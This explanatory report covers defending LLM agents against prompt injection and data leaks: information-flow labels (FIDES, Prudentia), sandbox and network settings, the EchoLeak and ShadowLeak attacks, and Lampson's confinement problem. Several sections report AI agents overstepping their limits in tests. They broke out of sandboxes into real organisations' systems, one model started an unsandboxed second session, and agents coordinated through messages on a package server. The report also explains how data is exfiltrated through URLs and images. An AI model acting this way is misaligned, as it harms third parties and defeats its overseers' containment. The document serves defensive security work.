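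The theorem also doesn't apply to agents, such as Codex, whose model chooses every call as it goes. Without a plan fixed before the first untrusted read, the reference agent has nothing to follow. Their operators can still put up a fence and run the four-step search on the tools that remain, but they can't rely on Dongol's proof. The theorem also assumes that the planner is right, so it offers no protection if the model misunderstands Alice's request and writes a harmful plan.

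Removing a tool never adds an effect in the four-step search, but it can make an agent lose relative security. Suppose a plan sends a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection sends the same secret through a web address. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent reveals the secret anyway. If the operator then withdraws the send tool, the reference agent reveals nothing, so the injected request counts as a leak. The agent is no longer relatively secure, even though the attacker learns no more than before. An operator who relies on relative security therefore has to check it again after any change to the tools.

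### Labels that follow the data

A simple fence withdraws the same tools no matter which untrusted text the agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a finer method developed at Microsoft. The system, FIDES, lets the model choose its tool calls as it goes but attaches labels to the data. One label records whether the data is trusted. Another records how confidential it is, either as public or secret or as the set of people who may read it.

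When the model produces something from several pieces of data, FIDES combines their labels. The result is untrusted if any of the inputs is untrusted, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, the readers of a summary of both are

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

FIDES labels the output as if everything in the prompt had affected it. This is safe but often too cautious, since a sentence based only on Ana's document gets the same label as one based on the whole prompt.

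Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels with a policy, for which Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. Under the trust rule, a call with serious consequences may go ahead only if untrusted data influenced neither the choice of tool nor the arguments. Under the confidentiality rule, a call that sends data may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read it. An agent can still obey an injection under the confidentiality rule, but the rule limits what it can disclose. Operators can relax the trust rule for particular arguments. For example, they can allow untrusted material in the text of a message but still require the recipient to come from a trusted source.

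With labels alone, one email from a stranger would make the whole context untrusted and block every later consequential call. FIDES avoids this by storing any tool result with a more restrictive label than the context in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. If a user asks the agent to send the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack, the model can request the emails, receive a variable and put its name into the call that sends the message. FIDES then replaces the name with the emails' text. The model hasn't read the emails, so they can't have influenced the decision to send or the choice of recipient.

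If the user wants a summary instead, FIDES passes the variable to a separate language model that has no tools and stores its answer in another variable. An injected instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but can't change where the summary goes.

Sometimes the main model has to know what the data contains. For example, a user may ask the agent to create a calendar event only if an email proposes a meeting. The system can limit the separate model to answering yes or no, and the policy can permit the main model to act on that answer. An attacker may be able to force a "yes", but can't fit a new instruction into it. The main model can also open a variable and read all of it, but that makes its context untrusted.

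These checks guarantee explicit secrecy: the agent doesn't copy private data to someone who shouldn't have it. An attacker may still infer something from which calls the agent makes. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent sends 1 or 0 depending on an answer that an injection has tied to Alice's private notes. Both numbers are public, so both pass a check on the data's labels, but the attacker learns something about the notes. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because noninterference, which would close it, would essentially forbid any call with publicly visible effects once the agent might have read something private.

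### What the checks cost on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary user tasks and 36 injection tasks, in which an attacker plants text meant to make the agent act on the attacker's behalf. Their 2025 results come from GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI models from 2024 that are much weaker than those now in use.

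With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 injections succeeded. With the policy checks on, none succeeded against either FIDES or a basic agent that had labels but no hidden variables. With variables but no checks, FIDES still let 21 injections succeed. The checks therefore stopped the attacks, and the variables mainly helped the agent complete its tasks.

The count of zero successful attacks depends partly on how Costa and colleagues set up the test. They marked as untrusted every field that any AgentDojo injection used, so the labels were sure to cover the attacks. A company would have to work out which fields strangers can write to. AgentDojo's own scoring also recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on. After inspecting cases like these, Costa and colleagues discounted them because the policy had blocked the call or permitted the action, or because the injection had changed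 only some text. An operator who cares about false text in a message might still count such a change as a successful attack.

The table gives the percentage of user tasks that each agent completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
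| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Average completion across the four settings fell from 84 per cent to 42 per cent when the basic agent had to pass the checks. FIDES raised it to 50 per cent. On travel tasks, FIDES did worse than the basic agent with checks, because the policy already allowed many of the travel tools in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16.

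A better model can't recover all of the loss. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust rule is meant to prevent. Costa and colleagues found that in about 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 43 per cent of the Slack tasks, the agent had to see what a tool returned before it could choose its next step. The share was only 5 per cent for office tasks and 10 per cent for travel.

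### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that such comparisons are unfair to label checks. Many real agents ask a person to approve every consequential call, whereas an agent with labels needs approval only for calls that fail the policy. The paper therefore measures how many approvals an agent needs over the tasks it completes, and how many tasks it can complete without any.

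The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES. It tells the model about the labels and policies, so the model can plan around them, and instructs the model to explain why it needs to open a variable before opening it. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. Suppose an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential call. The user has to approve all ten calls if the agent reads the email without an endorsement, but if the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten jobs without asking again.

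If the user endorses the email without noticing an instruction hidden in it, the agent can act on that instruction with the user's apparent approval. Asking the user to approve ten calls separately would give them a chance to notice the odd one, unless they have begun to approve calls without reading them.

Kolluri and colleagues tested four agents on AgentDojo with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025:

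| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The last column gives the average total for a run through all the tasks, counting only completed tasks. Prudentia completed slightly more tasks than FIDES with about a sixth of the approvals. With GPT-4o, however, Prudentia completed 42.5 per cent of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3 per cent for FIDES, and needed about three times as many approvals. Telling a model about the policy seems to help only if the model can plan well enough to use the information.

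No people took part in these tests, so the tests did not measure how well people review approval requests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would approve them in ordinary use and stop any that came from an injection. Their claim that no attack succeeds on AgentDojo depends on that assumption and on the design of the checks.

They also tested Prudentia on WASP, in which an agent uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit that contain planted instructions. The basic agent followed the attacker in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases, depending on the site and the model. Prudentia never did, and it needed no approvals. But these tasks suit hidden variables unusually well, because the user only asked the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, so the agent never had to read what strangers had written.

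The extra planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost about four to ten times as much per AgentDojo task as the basic agent with label checks, though the most expensive group of tasks averaged only about six cents each. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

They also point out that label checks can replace a person's approval only as a defence against injection. A model that reads only trusted data can still misunderstand a request or invent a fact. If PocketOS had labelled its own files as trusted, the trust rule would have let the agent delete the database.

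## Tools that can do almost anything

An operator can describe a refund function in one sentence because its code does one thing, but cannot do the same for a shell (which runs commands on a computer), a code interpreter (which runs programs the model writes), or a web browser. The four-step search starts from each tool's effects, and the effects of these three are whatever their environment allows.

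Suppose a coding agent has tools for reading files, writing files, sending email and running shell commands. If the operator removes the file-writing tool, the agent can still write files through the shell. It can also send email without the email tool if the shell can connect to the company's mail server and the machine holds a password for it. To limit this agent, the operator has to examine the files on the machine, the destinations it can connect to and the credentials stored on it, as well as the tool list.

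Some agents do need a shell, such as one Goel describes that uses it to search a project's code and run tests. The agent works in a container, a walled-off part of a computer with its own files. The container also holds keys for other services and can connect to the company's internal systems. Every command the agent runs can use those keys, even commands that don't need them. In another of Goel's scenarios, the task required only reading and writing files, and the agent had a tool for each. The agent still used the shell in four of ten runs, so it is worth removing a shell that the task doesn't need.

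A harness can refuse to start a command, but it has little control over what the command does once it is running. One command can run a script with thousands of steps or start other programs. OpenAI warns in its enterprise guide that a harness alone doesn't isolate an agent, and that isolation depends on the execution environment. While testing a new monitoring system, OpenAI found that a model had started a second Codex session with the sandbox and approvals switched off, which its task did not require. OpenAI judged this to be low severity. If the operating system confines a session and everything it starts, a second session stays confined whatever its own settings are.

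### Limits on the environment

The table compares five limits that operators commonly put on such tools.

| Limit | Harm removed | Harm left |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Disclosure, payment and disruption over the network | Deletion of files the agent can change; manipulation through its answers |
| Allowlist of domains | All of these at unlisted sites | Whatever the listed sites accept |
| Read-only web requests | Deletion, payment and other changes, at sites that follow the convention | Disclosure through the addresses requested |
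| Browser without logged-in sessions | Deletion, payment and disclosure through the user's accounts | Disclosure of anything in the prompt; spam and other anonymous posts |
| Disposable machine | Lasting damage to the user's own computer | Anything the agent does over the network before the machine is gone |

Cutting off the network reduces the potential harm the most, but the agent's work still leaves the machine when the task ends. If the agent wrote a harmful program and a developer runs it on a connected computer, the program has the developer's access.

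Limiting an agent to read-only requests works only if websites follow a convention. Each web request has a method, such as GET to ask for a page or POST to submit data. Websites aren't supposed to change anything in response to a GET, but some do, for example by canceling a subscription when someone opens a link.

A browser without logged-in sessions would have stopped the attack on ChatGPT Operator described earlier, because the agent copied the user's details from a site where the user was logged in. This protection fails if the agent can find a password and log in itself. Similarly, running an agent on a disposable machine protects the original copy of a project only if the machine holds no credentials the agent could use to change that copy.

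### Why fetching a page also sends data

An agent allowed to read any web page can also send data to anyone who runs a website, because it can include the data in the address it requests, as with the image addresses described earlier.

Blocking addresses that look suspicious helps less than it might seem to, because the choice of page also carries information. If an agent can choose among N ordinary pages on an attacker's site, each fetch can convey up to

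log₂ N bits

With 1,024 pages, each fetch reveals 10 bits, so 13 fetches would be enough to reveal a 128-bit key. Dongol's newsletter example is the smallest case, since whether a page was fetched revealed one bit.

The operator can prevent such leaks by controlling who receives the requests, or by answering them from a stored copy of the web. Codex's web search uses a stored index by default, so the sites in the results receive no live request. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's browsing in the same way. A stored copy can still contain injected instructions, and it doesn't include changes made after it was stored.

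### Codex's network settings

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex runs each task in a container. A setup script first installs the software the project needs, with access to the internet and any secrets the user has configured. The system then removes the secrets and starts the agent, by default without internet access. An injected instruction can't make the agent send out a secret at this stage, because the agent has neither the secret nor an internet connection. If the setup script saved a secret to a file, the agent could read it, and only the lack of internet access would prevent the agent from sending it out.

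According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users who turn on an agent's internet access can allow every domain, only domains they list, or a preset of about 70 that programmers often use to download software. They can also restrict requests to GET and two other read-only methods.

OpenAI illustrates the risk with a user who asks Codex to fix a fault reported on GitHub. The report contains a script that sends the project's latest commit, or saved change, to an outside server. If Codex can use every domain and method, the commit leaks. The preset list of allowed domains blocks the request because the server isn't on it. Allowing every domain but only read-only methods also blocks this script, which uses POST, but a script could still leak the commit by putting its text in the web address it requests. Willison thought it "sensible" that OpenAI leaves internet access off by default and offers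 an allowlist.

The preset list includes GitHub, GitLab and PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Anyone can open an account on these sites and read what others publish there, so the list limits which companies receive the data but not who eventually sees it. Blocking uploads as well prevents most of this exposure, but the agent can then no longer do tasks that require publishing something.

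On a user's own computer, Codex also starts without network access and can write only inside the project folder. Codex's settings folder inside it is read-only, which prevents the kind of change that let Amp extend its own permissions. But if the user turns on network access without the separate feature that applies domain rules, that access is unrestricted. Another option removes the sandbox and the approvals and switches web search from stored pages to live ones. An inventory has to record the settings in use, because they can't be inferred from the product's name or defaults.

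OpenAI documents some weaknesses in these controls. It calls one of its checks on host names "best-effort" and advises users who expect a hostile name server to add another control at a lower layer. It also warns that if a user runs Codex in a container with the sandbox off, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials.

By default, a firewall limited the internet access of GitHub's Copilot coding agent to a recommended allowlist. In July 2025, GitHub let customers add to the list, drop it or disable the firewall (GitHub, 2025). When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, so the customer learns which sites the agent tried to contact.

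### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, agents that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic considers its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment. This explanation fits some of the cases much better than others. Applied to all of them, it would imply that staff configured things wrongly and that withholding access works when done properly.

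Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on the company's review of 141,006 test runs. The models were doing exercises in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Across six runs, Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

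In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to go further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

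A configuration error explains almost all of this. No barrier separated Claude from the internet, and disconnecting the machines would have prevented all three breaches. Two companies wrongly assumed that the inventory was complete and that the machines were offline, and neither had checked every path. The sentence in the prompt may also have made this worse, since the models treated real systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic suggests that the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had stated that they had internet access.

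The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is harder to explain this way. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks (OpenAI, 2026). The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server that connected to the internet to download packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

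OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the agents found flaws in the package server's software that its maker did not know about. OpenAI's account shows no misconfigured settings.

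OpenAI connected the test machines to a server that was itself connected to the internet. If it had copied the packages in beforehand and left that server offline, the same flaw would not have led directly to the internet. The attack is strong evidence that passing its tests does not make a barrier equivalent to having no connection. It is not evidence against withholding access, because OpenAI had not fully withheld it.

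Mistakes in the response mattered too. An internal team had seen forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand its significance. They had the package server rebuilt, and by 8 July the agents were online again. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises these missed warnings. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Stopping the agents earlier might well have prevented the attack, but the server would still have had its flaws.

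On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web got past the network restrictions in one of OpenAI's training runs. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that a gap in the network filtering let the agent send questions to a public chatbot. After a test question succeeded, it sent 18 more. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and someone stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

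A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attributes the incident to a configuration error, and that seems right. But it happened two months after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had spent much of that time strengthening its network isolation. Such errors are apparently hard to eliminate even when people are looking for them, and an agent that keeps trying connections is likely to find the ones that remain. OpenAI also says that its training process already penalised this behaviour correctly, but the penalty did not prevent it.

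The UK AI Security Institute ran tests in which it deliberately gave agents open internet access. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while looking for a way into a simulated network, reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. It also registered accounts with outside companies. The agents had no explicit instructions about what they could and could not do with the internet, and the institute considers this a possible contributing cause. Clearer instructions might have made these actions less likely, but the open connection would still have allowed them.

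### Missing access and breachable barriers

An agent can't use a credential that nobody has issued or a connection that doesn't exist, however capable it is, so an operator can say that any harm requiring one is excluded by design. A filter or a proxy (a server that passes on requests) controls a connection that does exist, and the agent may get through if the software has a flaw or someone sets it up wrongly. A harm blocked this way is excluded only if the barrier holds, and a more capable model may be able to breach a barrier that stopped its predecessor.

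It is easy to confuse removing a capability with blocking it in software. On an internet-connected computer, "no network" usually means that software blocks every connection. This is stronger than an allowlist, because the software doesn't have to distinguish good requests from bad ones, but weaker than unplugging the machine. Removing a credential from the container is closer to true removal, provided that the agent can't reach the place where the credential is stored.

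An operator can find out which harms each barrier prevents by repeating the four-step search with one barrier removed at a time. Any harm that appears only when a barrier is removed is one that the barrier prevents. For OpenAI's test machines, removing the barrier at the package server would have added the server's internet connection to the search results in the first round, and every system reachable from it in later rounds.

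The number of runs matters as well. If an agent breaches a barrier with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a barrier fails on average once in 100,000 runs, the chance of at least one breach over 100,000 runs is about 63 per cent. Anthropic's review covered more than 100,000 runs. The 63 per cent figure holds only if agents can't help each other. In the Hugging Face attack, agents that were supposed to work separately left messages on the package server about what they had found, so one agent's discovery helped in many runs.

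A second barrier helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. If two barriers fail independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, an agent gets through both with probability p₁p₂. If both rely on the same software or the same list of settings, one mistake can open both. After the July attack, OpenAI built network controls meant to stop a single compromised machine or service from giving access to the internet. After the September incident, it added blocking at two independent layers.

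The probability p depends on the model as well as the barrier, so a test result applies only to models about as capable as the one used in the test. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the September incident and had teams of its own agents attack the defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this work and the move to offline environments. The agents found flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about, and OpenAI fixed them before resuming training on 1 October. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October.

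Most companies can't test a sandbox with models as strong as OpenAI's, but they can keep production credentials and private data off the machine, so an agent that breaks out has nothing of theirs to take or destroy. This does little to protect anyone else on the internet. Anthropic ran its tests on machines with no access to its customer data or sensitive internal systems, and the agents still broke into three other organisations.

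## Disclosure by an agent that can read but not act

A company can also remove every tool that changes anything. Suppose its staff use an agent that can search the company's files and email and answer questions, but can't change files, send messages or make payments. If the search tools really are read-only, R(P) no longer includes deletion or payment, and no injected instruction can add them. Disclosure is still possible, because the agent's answer may contain anything the agent has read.

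Leaks are also hard to notice and repair. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, observed that a program that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. A company that discovers a leak can change an exposed password, but it can't undo the disclosure of an employee's diagnosis.

### Four routes out

The agent may reveal information to someone who isn't entitled to it. If it searches with an account that can open every file, a junior employee who asks about next year's budget may receive a summary of planned redundancies. Staff may also learn of the redundancies if their manager, who is allowed to read the plan, asks the agent about it in a group chat they can see.

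An outsider may also see a side effect of the agent's work. As described earlier, fetched addresses and automatically loaded images can carry data out this way. Link previews can too. Chat services such as Slack fetch any posted link to show a preview, and Willison (2024) describes how this can send out private data in the link before anyone opens it. An app that posts to Slack can turn the previews off. A side effect may reveal only one bit, as in Dongol's newsletter example.

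A message the agent is asked to write may include information the recipient should not see. A buyer might ask for a reply to a supplier about a delivery date, and the agent might draft one that quotes an internal discussion of the highest price the company would pay. The recipient and purpose are both legitimate, so checking them would not catch the disclosure.

Finally, someone may work out a secret by combining answers that are harmless on their own. Suppose the agent gives only departmental pay totals. In March the total for 11 people is $880,000 a year, and in April, after one person joins, it is $955,000. If nobody else's pay changed, the new employee earns $75,000. A scan for confidential figures would find nothing in either answer. To prevent this, the harness would have to track what each person had already learned, and even then two colleagues could combine their answers.

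### EchoLeak

In 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal data by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published material. Copilot could read the victim's email and files but couldn't send email. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents and followed instructions hidden in the email. Its answer included an image whose address contained confidential text. The chat window loaded the image automatically, which sent the text to the attacker.

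Microsoft had tried to close this channel by letting the chat window load images only from approved domains. But one approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, so the request reached the attacker through Microsoft's own server. An inventory of Copilot's tools would not have revealed the leak, because the data left through the program that displayed the answers.

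An earlier Copilot leak required the victim to click a link. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), Microsoft fixed it in July 2024, and Amazon closed a similar channel in its Q assistant for businesses by no longer displaying links. EchoLeak needed no click, so even a careful user could not have stopped it.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the flaw became public in June, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and certain links from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some answers. They argue that Copilot's design would prevent EchoLeak if it never used mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. But an employee who asked about a project with a new supplier would get an answer that ignored the supplier's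 emails.

Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers, so EchoLeak is evidence that data could have leaked through this channel, but not that anyone lost data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's deep research feature, which searches many sources and writes a report. Researchers connected it to a Gmail inbox containing an email with hidden instructions. Deep research collected private data from the inbox and visited a web address that contained the data. The researchers reported that this worked every time in repeated tests. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring.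 A company can't close a channel like this at its own firewall without blocking the service, so it has to rely on the provider or disconnect the inbox.

### Checking each address

Even with a list of trusted sites, a request can start at an approved domain and end at an attacker's, because many reputable sites have links that forward the visitor to a different site. EchoLeak exploited one form of this weakness, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes another.

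OpenAI therefore checks the exact address. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if a separate crawler, a program that records public web pages, has already found it. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so it is unlikely to have recorded an address that an injection has just built from a user's secret. If the crawler hasn't recorded the address, ChatGPT tries another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that when the system detects that a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either blocks the request or shows the user that information and asks for confirmation.

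The check doesn't prevent an agent from leaking information by choosing among addresses that are already public. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its technical paper. The security blog Embrace The Red points out in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that the owner of a site with 36 indexed pages could assign one to each letter and digit. By the formula given earlier, each fetch could then convey up to log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits.

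Embrace The Red suggests letting the agent load each address only once per session. If the requests also arrive out of order, the site's owner learns only which of the N pages the agent fetched, which is at most N bits of information. With 36 pages, the limit is 36 bits, enough for a four-digit code (about 13.3 bits) but not for a paragraph of a contract. The limit would be higher for a site with thousands of pages.

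Such a check also has to cover every program that displays the agent's output. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, was missing from the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone. Willison had been impressed by the design of the tool Anthropic's Claude uses to fetch web pages, but in 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in it.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, that cuts off most of ChatGPT's contact with outside systems. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 for business, education and healthcare customers and extended it to personal accounts in June. It is optional, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists these changes:

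- ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages.
- It can't retrieve images from the web and may not display images in ordinary answers.
- Deep research is unavailable, as is agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates a browser.
- Users can't let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor, connect to the network.
- ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, though users can still upload them.

The image restriction addresses the kind of channel that EchoLeak used, and turning off deep research removes the feature that ShadowLeak exploited.

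OpenAI says that when an agent reads stored pages, no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This protects the user only if OpenAI made the copy independently of the request. If the cache fetched missing pages on demand, it would send out the address it was supposed to withhold. Without on-demand fetching, the cache will lack some pages.

Willison (2026) thought the setting looked "really good", because ordinary software enforces the limits and a prompt injection can't override them. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker. In his view, the route for sending data out is by far the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making a system much less useful. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports, however, that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful.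 Which of them is right depends on the task. Someone who wants a summary of uploaded contracts loses little, but someone comparing today's prices can hardly use the setting.

OpenAI says Lockdown Mode may leave some risk of disclosure through apps that are still enabled, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques. Its current help page describes "limiting" requests that could carry data to an attacker. In February, the page described "deterministically preventing" them, according to the text quoted in Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks*.

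Injected text can still reach the model in Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI says this text can make an answer wrong. The mode does not change ChatGPT's memory or conversation sharing, and users can turn it off for a single chat. If ChatGPT saves a private detail to memory during a locked chat, an injection in a later, unlocked chat might cause ChatGPT to send that detail out.

### Reading as a source of secrets

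Many companies want ChatGPT to use outside services even in Lockdown Mode. In workspaces that a company manages, its administrators decide which apps, and which actions within them, remain available. OpenAI's help page ranks these permissions by the risk that data will escape:

| Permission | Rating | How it could contribute to a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing through an untrusted app | High | The app's operator receives whatever the agent sends |
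| Writing through a trusted app where outsiders may see the result | High | An outsider reads what the agent wrote |
| Writing through a trusted app where only trusted people see the result | Medium | The write leaks data if the list of readers is wrong |
| Reading through a trusted app | Medium | The agent obtains secrets that another tool could send out |
| Searching an index that administrators manage | Medium | The same, with fewer live requests to outside services |

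An untrusted app is risky even if the agent only reads from it, because the app receives the text of every search, as an outside host for the shop's help pages would.

OpenAI calls reading through a trusted app a lower-risk sink because it changes nothing an attacker could observe. But it is still a source of sensitive data. Suppose an administrator enables an app that reads the company's contracts and later adds one that posts to a channel shared with suppliers. The agent can now send a contract to a supplier, even though its permission to read contracts hasn't changed, so the administrator has to repeat the four-step search after adding any app.

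### The confinement problem

In a 1973 paper, Lampson asked how to run a program on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone but its caller, which he named the confinement problem. He imagined a customer using a service whose owner might want the customer's data. An agent that has read an injected instruction is in much the same position as that service, since a stranger may control what it does with the data.

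Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. The service could write the data to storage, such as a file that its owner can read. It could use a legitimate channel, for instance by encoding data in the amount it bills. Or it could use a covert channel, one not intended for communication. For example, it could alternate between heavy and light computing, and another program on the same machine could read the pattern from changes in speed.

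The bill shows how to shrink a channel. If the system restricts the form of the bill, Lampson wrote, the bill can convey only a few bits or tens of bits. The online shop's agent has a similar channel in its refunds. If it may choose any amount from one cent to $50, there are 5,000 possible amounts, so each refund can convey up to

log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3 bits

to the customer who receives it, and two refunds could convey a four-digit code. If it may refund only whole dollars, there are 50 amounts and at most 5.6 bits. Lampson's way of reaching zero was to let the caller determine what goes into the channel, which he called masking. For the shop, this means that the harness calculates the refund from the order. The amount then tells the customer nothing about what else the agent has read, though the agent's decision to give a refund or withhold it can still convey one bit.

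Covert channels are harder to mask. Lampson noted that noise doesn't remove them, because a sender with any observable effect, however slight, can encode a message so that it gets through reliably. To block them, the system might have to slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity. He also thought there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so a proof that nothing leaks may leave out a channel.

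Later work mostly supports this. In a 1975 reply, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably. According to a security standard from the US agency NIST, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth*, covert channels usually can't be eliminated completely without a significant loss of performance. Under the standard, organisations set a maximum rate for the covert channels they have identified and reduce each channel to it.

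A channel that carries at most C bits per second can leak no more than C × T bits in T seconds. At one bit per second, copying a one-gigabyte database would take about 250 years, but copying a 128-bit key would take just over two minutes. Limiting bandwidth can therefore protect a large database but does almost nothing to protect a password. An agent that runs for days can also leak more than one that answers a single question.

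Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program, and he considered it quite impractical. He also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, which would rule out the memory features many agents now have.

### Keeping the data from the agent

An operator can avoid having to find every channel by not giving the agent the secret. Let D(s, a) be everything the agent receives when the secret is s and an attacker sends a, and let O(s, a) again be what the attacker observes. If the secret can affect the attacker's observations only through the agent, then for any two possible secrets s and s′,

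D(s, a) = D(s′, a) for every a  ⟹  O(s, a) = O(s′, a) for every a

An agent can't reveal a secret if the material it receives would be the same whatever the secret was, even if it obeys every injected instruction and has an open internet connection. This condition is called noninterference. It is too strict for a secret that the agent needs for its task but easy to meet for one that it never receives. The difficult part is making sure that the material doesn't depend on the secret, including through error messages, search results and other facts from which someone could infer it.

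Redaction removes the secret from a document before the agent reads it. In the payroll case from Singapore's framework, the agent received reference numbers instead of salaries and bank details. But an agent limited in this way can't tell an employee why her pay fell by $200. Redaction is also less reliable for ordinary prose than for fixed fields. Software can recognise most card numbers, but it may not recognise that "I missed the delivery because I was back at the clinic" reveals something about a customer's health. Removing a name doesn't help much if the document still identifies the person as "the only lawyer in the Lisbon office".

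Filtering by user at the source means that the system holding the data returns only what the person asking is allowed to see. OpenAI says that connecting an app to ChatGPT doesn't override the permissions in the connected system. If those permissions are right, a junior employee's question about the budget can't bring up a redundancy plan they aren't allowed to see. The permissions often need correcting first, because nobody may have noticed that a folder was open to the whole company until an agent made it easy to search. The operator also has to check a person's permissions before giving them an answer stored for someone else.

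This filter doesn't protect the user from an outside attacker, because the agent can still read everything the user can, which is all the access EchoLeak needed. Companies can also label sensitive files and prevent Copilot from summarising them, even for people who are allowed to open them (Microsoft, 2025). This only works if someone labels the files correctly, and people with access then have to read the files themselves.

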